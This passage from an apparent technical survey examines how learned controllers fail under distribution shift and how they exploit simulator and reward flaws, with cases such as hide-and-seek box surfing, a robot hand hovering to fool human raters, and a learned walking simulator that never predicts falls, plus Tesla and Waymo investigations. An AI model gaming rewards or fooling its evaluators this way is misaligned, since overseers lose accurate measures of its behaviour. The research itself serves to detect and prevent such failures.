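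*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that varies both the kind and the strength of disturbance. It applies 22 disturbances, including blurred images, misleading instructions, faulty readings of the arm's own position and delayed commands. Each is applied at three strengths to 40 tasks, with five starting situations per task. Adding 200 undisturbed runs brings the total to 13,400 runs per VLA, or 93,800 for the seven tested.

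Two of the seven, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, succeeded in 95 percent of undisturbed runs. Under disturbance, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38 percent and AVA-VLA in 49.67 percent, a difference of 7.71 points. The exact tie is partly luck, since each had only 200 undisturbed runs and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 percent. The difference under disturbance is based on 13,200 runs each and is much too large to be chance for these tasks.

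About 3 of the 7.71 points come from a single disturbance, which adds irrelevant clauses after the correct instruction. Under it, AVA-VLA failed almost every time, while GR00T-N1.7 kept well over half its success rate. The two would be closer in a workplace where nobody adds such clauses. The overall score also depends on the choice of disturbances, ten of which affect the images and only two the physical scene.

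OpenVLA-OFT likewise failed almost completely when its instruction contained an irrelevant clause, although Fei and colleagues had found that it often succeeded without any instruction. An instruction can therefore disrupt a VLA that hardly needs one.

Results at the three strengths show how suddenly performance fails. Chen and colleagues report what percentage of its undisturbed success rate each VLA keeps. With motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent at the weakest level, 28.6 percent at the middle one and 2.2 percent at the strongest, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 percent at all three. But TBD-VLA kept only 0.5 percent when it received no readings of its own joints. Four of the other VLAs did about as well without any joint readings as they did when a reading was occasionally missing. Delayed commands harmed all seven VLAs, which kept between 15.7 and 44.5 percent with a delay of five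 simulation steps.

Even gentle disturbances lowered success rates considerably, and none of the seven VLAs kept more than 79 percent of its success rate in any of the five groups of disturbances. TBD-VLA lost about a third of its successes to the weakest blur, but almost no more as the blur became three times as wide. One possible explanation is that something besides the named disturbance differed between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Passing the undisturbed images through the same software with the blur set to zero would test this.

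### New workloads for a computing service

The same design works for controllers that manage software. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how many copies of an online service should run at once. Too few copies make the service slow, and too many waste money. Every 15 seconds, the controller reads six values, such as processor load and response time, and adds or removes up to two copies. It receives a small penalty for each copy and a larger one whenever responses are too slow or too many requests fail.

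They trained six reinforcement-learning algorithms in simulation on traffic that wandered randomly between 30 and 250 requests per minute. Then they froze the controllers and ran them on five other traffic patterns. For comparison, they used the standard rule for this job:

new number of copies = current number × processor load / 70, rounded up

If three copies run at a load of 90 percent, the rule sets a target of four. The table gives the average number of violations per run for the rule and the PPO-trained controller.

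| Traffic | PPO | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (used in training) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| Sudden threefold spike | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute PPO's last two results to its training, which never included sudden surges. They say the fixed rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on training data. The rule was also the cheapest acceptable option under all six kinds of traffic. On irregular bursts, PPO had 54 percent fewer violations but cost 24 percent more.

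The figures support only part of this explanation. PPO already had 12.6 violations on its own training traffic, and this number varied so much between training runs that the rise to 13.7 is no evidence that PPO performed worse. Bursts also seem to be harder for any controller, since violations rose from 10.8 to 30.0 even for the rule, which learned nothing from the training traffic. To separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from that of difficult traffic, the experimenters would have to train a second PPO controller on bursts. If it also had about 14 violations, the difficulty of the traffic would be the cause.

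The violation counts call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a step on which the service missed its targets, and a run has 240 steps, so a run should have at most 240 violations. However, their results for one of the other algorithms include an average of 988.6. They also write in their summary that the best learned controllers beat the rule on sudden spikes, but in their results the best learned controller had 18.9 violations and the rule had 15.0.

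A fixed rule can also fail when conditions change. This one relies on processors being busy whenever the service is busy. If requests begin to wait for a slow database, the processors go idle, and the rule removes copies of the service while customers are still waiting.

An experimenter can also test a language-model agent that learned to use simulated software tools, such as a booking system or a payment service, by freezing the agent, giving it the same requests and changing one property of one tool. Suppose the simulated refund tool takes amounts in euros, but the real one takes cents. The agent enters 40 for a refund of 40 euros, the tool confirms the payment, and the customer receives 40 cents. The agent's report and the tool's reply look the same as in a correct run, so the experimenter has to compare the payment records. If another language model plays the customer, the experimenter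 also needs many runs, because that model's replies vary even when nothing else has changed.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the experiments with robot arms, it is often unclear whether a controller has learned the wrong goal or just a fixed movement. Langosco and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment to separate the two. They used the game CoinRun, which generates a new level each time, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't help. The program starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training.

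The researchers measured skill by how often the program died or got stuck on levels like those in training. They also counted how often it missed the coin but still reached the end on levels where the coin was placed at random. The program ran past the coin in several training runs with different random seeds. Further tests indicated that it was heading right rather than towards the wall that had always stood beside the coin.

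A program that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a program would collect an invisible coin by accident. The real program missed the coin somewhat less often than a program that couldn't see it would, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. It had apparently learned a weak tendency to move toward the coin along with a much stronger tendency to go right.

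The researchers then trained more programs with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. The original levels had varied in layout and enemies, but this had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Small variations during training do not always help so much. In a second game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner during training, the mouse still relied on the location, and this changed only once the region was quite large. The result probably differs from CoinRun because going to the corner still brings the mouse close to cheese that is a few cells away, while going right can miss a coin in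 the middle of a level completely.

A controller can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means to a reward, as happened in a third game. The program had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the program was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

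All three results come from simple games in which the experimenters knew which features had occurred together in training. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their world of coloured spheres, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one game. These results don't show how often the pattern occurs in working machines, because the experimenters made the features coincide on purpose.

### Combined changes and untested ones

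A machine in use rarely meets one change at a time. A robot arm that moves to a new factory may get a new camera position, different lighting and a different starting pose on the same day. Fei and colleagues propose a measure for how two changes A and B interact. They test all four combinations equally often and compute, among the successful attempts only,

Δ = p(A and B) − p(A) · p(B)

A negative value means that the two changes together reduce success more than their separate effects predict. Δ is zero exactly when the success rate under both changes equals the product of the success rates under each change alone, divided by the undisturbed rate. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates are 97.1 percent undisturbed, 59.7 percent with a moved camera and 37.2 percent with a new starting pose. If the changes do not interact, it should succeed in about 23 percent of attempts with both. If it succeeded in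 only 10 percent, Δ would be −0.03, and the tests of each change alone would not have revealed the extra loss.

Testing every combination of disturbances quickly becomes impractical. The 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR, at three strengths each, make 66 settings. They form 231 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of strengths, which makes 2,079 settings. At 200 runs per setting, testing all the pairs would take 415,800 runs for a single VLA, and testing groups of three would take twenty times as many. Chen and colleagues leave combined disturbances and real robots to later work.

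Experiments also test only the changes that experimenters think of. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published robustness experiments by where the change occurred and found none that changed how the sensors report a state or how the hardware computes a command. Their selection was not systematic, and the robot-arm benchmarks do move cameras. But in their own grid world, displacing the agent's view hurt two of the three algorithms more than any other change did. The robot-arm benchmarks have similar gaps. For example, none of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus delays a command, so a VLA could pass every test and still fail on a robot with a slow network connection.

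## Experiments in which controllers exploit a simulator or a reward

In the experiments above, something changed after training. A controller can also fail because it learned during training to exploit a mistake in the simulator or the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning programs, most of them first-hand. They separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. Engineers fix a flawed reward by changing what it rewards, and a flawed simulator by correcting its physics or rules.

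### How training finds an error

A controller's score in the simulator is its real score plus an error:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training maximises the sum of the real score and any error in measuring it, so an error in the controller's favour counts as much as real skill. Suppose real scores lie between 0 and 5, and the error is 0 for 999 behaviours out of 1,000 and 10 for the remaining one. A tester who samples behaviours at random measures an average error of only 0.01. A search through 1,000 random behaviours has a 63 percent chance of including the faulty one, which always scores highest if it is included. Reinforcement learning can find it faster, because it moves towards any behaviour that earns even part of the false reward.

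More test runs in the same simulator do not reveal the error e(π), because the score still includes it when the runs start from new positions. The same equation describes a wrong reward, with the stated reward in place of the simulated score. The tests that can reveal the fault depend on whether it is in the simulator or the reward.

| Test of the finished controller | The physics is wrong | The reward is wrong |
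|---|---|---|
| More runs with the same simulator and reward | The score is high again | The score is high again |
| The same reward in another simulator or on the machine | The score drops, unless both simulators share the error | The score is high again |
| A direct measure of the real aim in the same simulator | The result often looks good, because the false physics produces it | The result is poor |

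The theorems on hackable rewards and exploitable simulators show that rewards and simulators almost always contain errors that a controller could exploit. Experiments are needed to find out when training leads a controller to exploit them.

### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known case of a faulty simulated world, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps in the physics program MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent.

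After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the field. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because a player could push itself along without touching the ground, and any box it held moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

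The flaw had been there from the start but was discovered only roughly 270 million games after the ramp defence. A long period without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is sound. The researchers also recorded how far the boxes moved, but box riding raised this figure only slightly.

Dharna and colleagues report that early versions of the hide-and-seek game had an endless floor, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The developers enclosed the field and added a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside it. Later the hiders found they could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and force it through the new wall, out of the seekers' reach.

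Patching works better when engineers know which behaviour to remove. In some navigation simulators, a robot that hits a wall slides along it, and programs learn to exploit this. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which changing how the simulator handles collisions raised the correlation between simulated and real results from 0.603 to 0.875.

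### A learned simulator that almost never predicted a fall

Learned simulators have errors that no programmer wrote. Dharna and colleagues recall that in 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs disappear as they formed, which doesn't happen in the real game. The same problem now arises in training robot arms. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can produce plausible video of a success that is physically wrong, so that further training of a VLA reinforces the error. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), adds that very random exploration makes the robot's movements jerky and the simulator's false predictions worse.

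In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined how such errors affect a walking robot. Singh studied the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. The network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, and each step represents 1/50 of a second. Controllers train on 100-step runs predicted by the network.

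Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs matched the published program exactly, and trained it on 200 seconds of simulated trotting data that the developers had released. For testing, Singh built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo. The developers' controller fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model, so it was possible to pass the test.

Controllers trained in three rebuilt simulators earned imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13, while one trained in the developers' released simulator earned 2.07. Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In the MuJoCo model, however, the three controllers from the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes, while the one from the released simulator fell in 10 percent. Choosing the controller with the highest imagined return would therefore have selected one that fell in every MuJoCo episode.

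The recording contains no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true history before a real fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. The failed controllers had also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' controller. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a similar "success bias" in learned simulators for VLAs that train only on expert demonstrations, and its remedy is to include many failures in the data.

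The failure to predict falls is probably not the whole explanation. The released simulator also predicted none of the eight falls of the controller trained in it, yet that controller stayed upright in the other 72 episodes. The rebuilt versions had only about 0.13 percent of the data the developers report and lacked the original's penalty for uncertain predictions.

Singh then generated 6 million steps of broader data in the MuJoCo model, including random movements and runs by poor controllers. A simulator trained on this data predicted the test physics better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' controller fell in 39 percent of episodes in the new simulator, compared with none in the released one. None of the controllers Singh trained in simulators built from such data could walk. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in scaling the data and to too little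 training.

### More accurate copies with worse controllers

The last experiment started from the released simulator, which was known to work. Singh trained it briefly on data from the MuJoCo model and tested 18 copies saved along the way. All 18 predicted the robot's motion 1 and 8 steps ahead better than the original did, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to cause such a failure.

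A copy counted as failing if most of its two or three controllers scored below 0.15 for walking, on a scale where standing still scores 0.069 and the developers' controller scores 0.942. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed. However, only two copies were more accurate than the original at 100 steps, the length of the imagined training runs, so the result is mainly a warning against choosing copies by short-range tests.

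How well the developers' controller followed its speed commands inside each simulator was a better guide to how well newly trained controllers walked. Across the 19 simulators, the two had a rank correlation of 0.79, while the correlation for accuracy at 8 steps was about −0.4. This test takes little compute, but it requires a controller that engineers already trust. Because all 19 simulators came from the same original, the test may also measure only how far each had moved from it. The main comparisons that Singh planned in advance were inconclusive.

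A single researcher with AI assistance did this work on a 2017 laptop, and no other group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground in a hand-built physics model, with no hardware tests. Training was short, and even the best controllers in the first full comparison fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes, so longer training might change which simulators work.

### Penalizing uncertainty

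The released simulator has a safeguard against exploitation. Five output networks predict the next state, and training subtracts their disagreement σ from the reward, multiplied by a fixed weight λ:

r̃ = r − λσ

The penalty should keep the controller away from states where the simulator is unreliable. Singh found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. Part of this correlation arises because errors and disagreement both grow during a run, but a correlation of 0.42 remained after accounting for that.

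The disagreement between the five networks, σ, was far too small. If σ were a correct standard deviation, about 68 percent of outcomes would fall within one σ of the prediction. At 100 steps only 4.6 percent did, even though the released simulator may have been trained on the same data. The networks share 89 percent of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The program also gives all five their average prediction as the next input, which keeps their predictions close together. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one σ rose to 33 percent.

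A larger λ would correct an estimate that was always too small by the same factor, but here the factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. A λ that is right for the first step is about 4.7 times too small by the end of the run.

The penalty can also create a new exploit. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the five networks' predictions differed more, and the penalty exceeded any reward the controller could get by walking. The controller learned to end imagined episodes immediately to avoid further penalties, so their length fell from 228 steps to 1. *HaWMPO* (2026) takes a related approach for robot arms, using a separate network to score each imagined sequence of movements for false predictions. Because that network is also learned, a controller trained against it may exploit its errors.

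### A simulator that threw objects out of baskets

Simulator errors can also lead testers to blame a controller for failures it did not cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

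They wrote a program, SimuGuard, that records every physics step and applies a three-stage rule:

1. It looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second and has just changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in a 4-millisecond step. Within 240 milliseconds the object must also travel at least 4 centimetres, and either fly freely for a moment or stay in violent contact with its container.
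2. It compares the object's peak speed with √(2gΔz), the speed it would gain by falling from its earlier height, and keeps the case only if the object is more than 1.5 times as fast.
3. It discards the case if the robot had been pushing something that carried the object along, such as the basket, and the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as its carrier.

People then check the flagged cases. On the can task, five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so the program is useful for selecting episodes to review but can't correct scores by itself.

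| Benchmark | Physics engine | Controller | Episodes with an ejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, five container tasks | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 59 of 260 |
| RoboTwin, all 50 tasks | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 80 of 2,060 |
| RoboDojo, four tasks | PhysX | XR-1 | 7 of 40 |
| Libero | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 2 of 400 |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 5 of 300 |

On the five container tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection, but the simulator did not necessarily cause all 40. When Zhou and colleagues replayed these 40 episodes with the same commands but limited how fast the engine could push the object away, 21 passed. With the same limit, 10 of the 19 successes with an ejection became failures. The simulator error had helped the controller too, since some cans had flown out and landed back in the basket. Overall, the success rate rose from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. As a control, they applied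 the limit to 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. It made the engine place the can about two centimetres inside the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching, and the engine then removed this false overlap in one step. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and another controller, HyVLA, in 94 instead of 90. The repair put LingBot-VA ahead, but the gap could be chance, since HyVLA succeeded in 196 of a further 200 episodes. This is the most convincing of the patches described here because the researchers traced the error to its cause and checked the repair on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA's success rate barely changed.

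### Checking in a second simulator

Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket in 300 resting positions, with no robot present. The can flew out in 91 percent of them under PhysX and 5 percent under MuJoCo. A second simulator with a different physics engine would therefore have exposed this error quickly. RoboTwin and RoboDojo run on different simulation platforms, but both use PhysX, and objects flew out in both.

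MuJoCo also has errors, such as letting the ramp pass through the wall. In Libero, which uses MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states have objects partly inside the floor or a table. These objects come to rest before the controller acts, so the overlaps barely affect the scores.

When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. To address this, Singh required the developers' controller to walk in the MuJoCo model before testing any new ones. Zhou and colleagues gave recorded positions directly to the collision program. With the smaller threshold, all 20 false contacts they had traced disappeared and four real ones remained. Agreement is less informative when both simulators leave out the same thing, such as gearbox wear.

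### Wrong rewards and more capable controllers

Testing controllers in a second simulator does not help if the score rewards the wrong behavior. Singh first ranked nine simulators by the reward their controllers earned in the MuJoCo model. Two simulators with badly damaged predictions came third and fourth because their controllers stood still and never fell. Singh then introduced the walking score, which gives almost nothing for standing still.

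In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how flawed rewards affect controllers of different ability. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks, trained networks of very different sizes on them, and measured the true reward separately.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | True reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No drop |
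| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic | Health costs weighted too lightly | No drop |
| Epidemic | Political costs left out | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid, a flying game | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No drop |
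| Blood glucose | Health risk without treatment costs | Drop, but not a sudden one |

When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger networks blocked the on-ramp instead, a case that Laidlaw and colleagues later used as an example. Testing the small networks would not have revealed this problem, and extrapolating from their results would not have predicted the sudden drop in performance with larger networks.

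Pan and colleagues also varied ability through training time and the precision of the controller's actions. In Riverraid, where the stated reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but with longer training the true reward first rose along with the stated one and then fell. In the traffic task, when the controller could choose its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the stated reward stayed about the same, so the drop did not show in the training curve.

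When the researchers changed the reward to penalize shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more true points, so greater capability did not always make matters worse. But some controllers exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, earning a high reward for surviving without shooting. The researchers devised all nine reward flaws themselves, in simulated tasks, so the five drops are little evidence of how often rewards in industry go wrong.

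### Robots and faulty sensors

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a flaw modelled on real failures of motion sensors in legged robots. A fast-moving robot receives a false bonus of ten times the contact force whenever it hits the ground hard enough. A standard training method achieved less true reward with the bonus than without it. In a second task, a robot arm could collect reward by holding its hand in a certain region, as if pressing a button. Random movements rarely uncovered this reward, but the method consistently learned to collect it once the arm's target happened to lie in that region.

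The proposed remedy begins with data from random behaviour, so it works when the exploit is hard to find by chance. That condition seems reasonable for a hidden button, but less so for a fault that occurs in ordinary use, such as a sensor that fails whenever the robot lands hard.

*The Open Ant* (2026) points out that learning on the real machine avoids errors in the simulator. In its early experiments, a behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation could not be reproduced on the physical robot. However, learning on hardware also causes wear, and the robot wore holes in its feet.

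Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search program to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal. The circuit's score was nearly perfect, but it had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The reward was wrong because the scoring program sampled only two milliseconds at a time, over which these signals looked stable. Bird and Layzell discovered the problem when they looked at the output on an oscilloscope.

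### Measuring the real aim separately

The oscilloscope worked because it had no part in the score. Engineers can do the same by recording results such as travel time, falls or completed tasks separately from the training reward, as Pan and colleagues did. This helps only if the separate measure covers the part of the aim that the reward leaves out. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, described by Dharna and colleagues, rewards rose as expected. The researchers then watched the games and saw that the learned programs were moving their units outside the area where they had control, which handed the units over to the game's capable built-in program. A separate count of battles won would have looked just as good. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the rule at the boundary.

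Human judgement can be wrong too. In another of these cases, people watched video and judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold the object without grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, recommends scoring each run twice, once with the checker used in training and once with several others that the controller has never trained against. A controller that has really improved should pass both. The other checkers have to stay out of training because engineers calibrate a failure detector on runs from a particular controller. If they then train the controller against that detector, the controller's behaviour changes and the calibration may no longer hold.

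## Accidents and investigations of deployed systems

Researchers deliberately caused or searched for the failures in the experiments above. On public roads, conditions such as fog aren't controlled, and investigators have to work out after an accident what input the controller received, what it did and what warning the driver got.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under a human driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when camera visibility becomes too poor. This system is a runtime monitor, a program that watches a controller in use and raises an alarm.

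The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. Neither stage is a finding that the cars are defective.

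| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes under investigation | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The detector does not notice that the cameras are degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The allegation became narrower as the investigation grew because of what NHTSA found in the crashes it reviewed. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), its closing summary of the first stage, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers 28 metres in a second, so a warning one second before impact helps the driver little more than no warning. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had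 lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

If the allegation is correct, this is a silent failure. The car keeps steering, the screen shows no warning, and the driver has no particular reason to take over. In its first letter to Tesla, in November 2024, NHTSA suggested that drivers may not know that they must judge where the system can be used. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. Both statements are cautious inferences from crash reports.

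Several of the 24 requests in the July letter concern how a warning can fail to reach the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers, though it does not link the change to any particular crash. It also asks about updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

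Other requests concern two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The regulator asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training data contained, how often each version was right and wrong, and at what threshold it triggers. These questions imply that Tesla trained the detector from examples. If so, the detector, like the controller, can encounter conditions that its training data didn't cover. These may well be the same conditions for both, because both sets of training data contain few examples of rare weather.

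Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself (28 November 2023). Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This claim is weak, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the driver still hit something, and Tesla did not claim that the update would have made a difference in the other six. In the summary that opened the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extends its concern to the updated detector and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. At that point NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

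Tesla has said that FSD requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted in a 2025 email that Tesla had said the same in its manuals and in earlier statements to the regulator. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. Some of its advertising makes broader claims. The July letter quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

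Most of Tesla's technical case is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, because competitors could learn from them. Tesla says these parts include its assessment of an incident and its analysis of how effective FSD is.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for lists of crashes and driver alerts. In October Digital Trends, a technology news site, still described the investigation as under way. So far NHTSA has documented crashes and stated a concern, but it has not determined that a defect exists.

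### Robotaxis that noticed the hazard, or drove past the signs

A controller can respond wrongly even when its detector works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes such a case with a driverless taxi. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt.

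Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars with the affected software. As an interim remedy, introduced the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to stop sending cars where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It did not change the cars' driving behaviour. This approach quickly avoids a distribution shift, but it depends on accurate forecasts and maps of where the water will be. In early May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

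Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar failure to respond correctly to something the system had detected. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The third recall covers 3,871 cars and also involves failures of recognition. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closed lane. Waymo says the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other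 hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

After the Bay Area events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again and changed the software itself. The update helps cars recognize these zones, gives the zones more priority over other hazards, and slows cars down when they might be in one. All driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

The sequence shows how a repair can fit the reported cases too closely. A person would see both closed ramps and coned-off lanes as construction zones, but the April measures did not prevent the May events. Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistake at the same place, as seven did here within a day. With human drivers, the next one may well read correctly a row of cones that the last one misread.

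The filings show that Waymo's cars handled floods and unusual lane closures badly, but Waymo does not state in them what the training had covered. Both situations may well have been rare in training, though a lack of examples may not have been the main problem in the flood, since the car recognized the water.

### The X-15 and Ariane 501

The completed investigations of two older accidents, involving the X-15 and Ariane, traced the failures further than is possible from the public documents on Tesla and Waymo. Engineers designed the X-15's self-adjusting flight controller and wrote Ariane's guidance software by hand, so neither system learned from training data. The accidents are still relevant to reuse because in both cases a controller with a good record met conditions that its design did not allow for.

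The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space and back within minutes. Control surfaces that work well in dense air have almost no effect at that height. The controller in the third X-15, the MH-96, therefore adjusted its own gain, the strength with which it responded to an error. It raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, and held it there. This led to a high gain in thin air. As the plane came down, the trembling was supposed to increase, causing the controller to lower the gain.

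On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the control system of an X-15 rocket plane early in its flight. The plane drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, and the pilot, Michael Adams, did not correct it. NASA's accident board attributed this to distraction, a misread cockpit display and possibly vertigo. Engineers on the ground could not warn him because the control room had no display of the plane's heading. At about 70 kilometres, the plane went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

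The plane came out of the spin at about 36 kilometres, in a steep dive but with enough height left to recover. However, the controller had begun a sustained pitching oscillation, which kept its gain from falling as it normally would. At 20 kilometres the air was more than ten times as dense as at 36, so the same commands had a far greater effect. The oscillation grew until the plane broke apart, killing Adams.

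The MH-96 contributed to the crash but was not its only cause, since the plane was already in a spin before the oscillation began. The accident shows that a controller that adapts to new conditions still works only within a limited range of them. The MH-96's adjustment rule relied on the size of a small tremble to indicate whether the gain was right, and this indicator failed during the violent recovery from the spin. The lack of a heading display is a simpler example of how a failure can go unnoticed, and the board recommended adding one.

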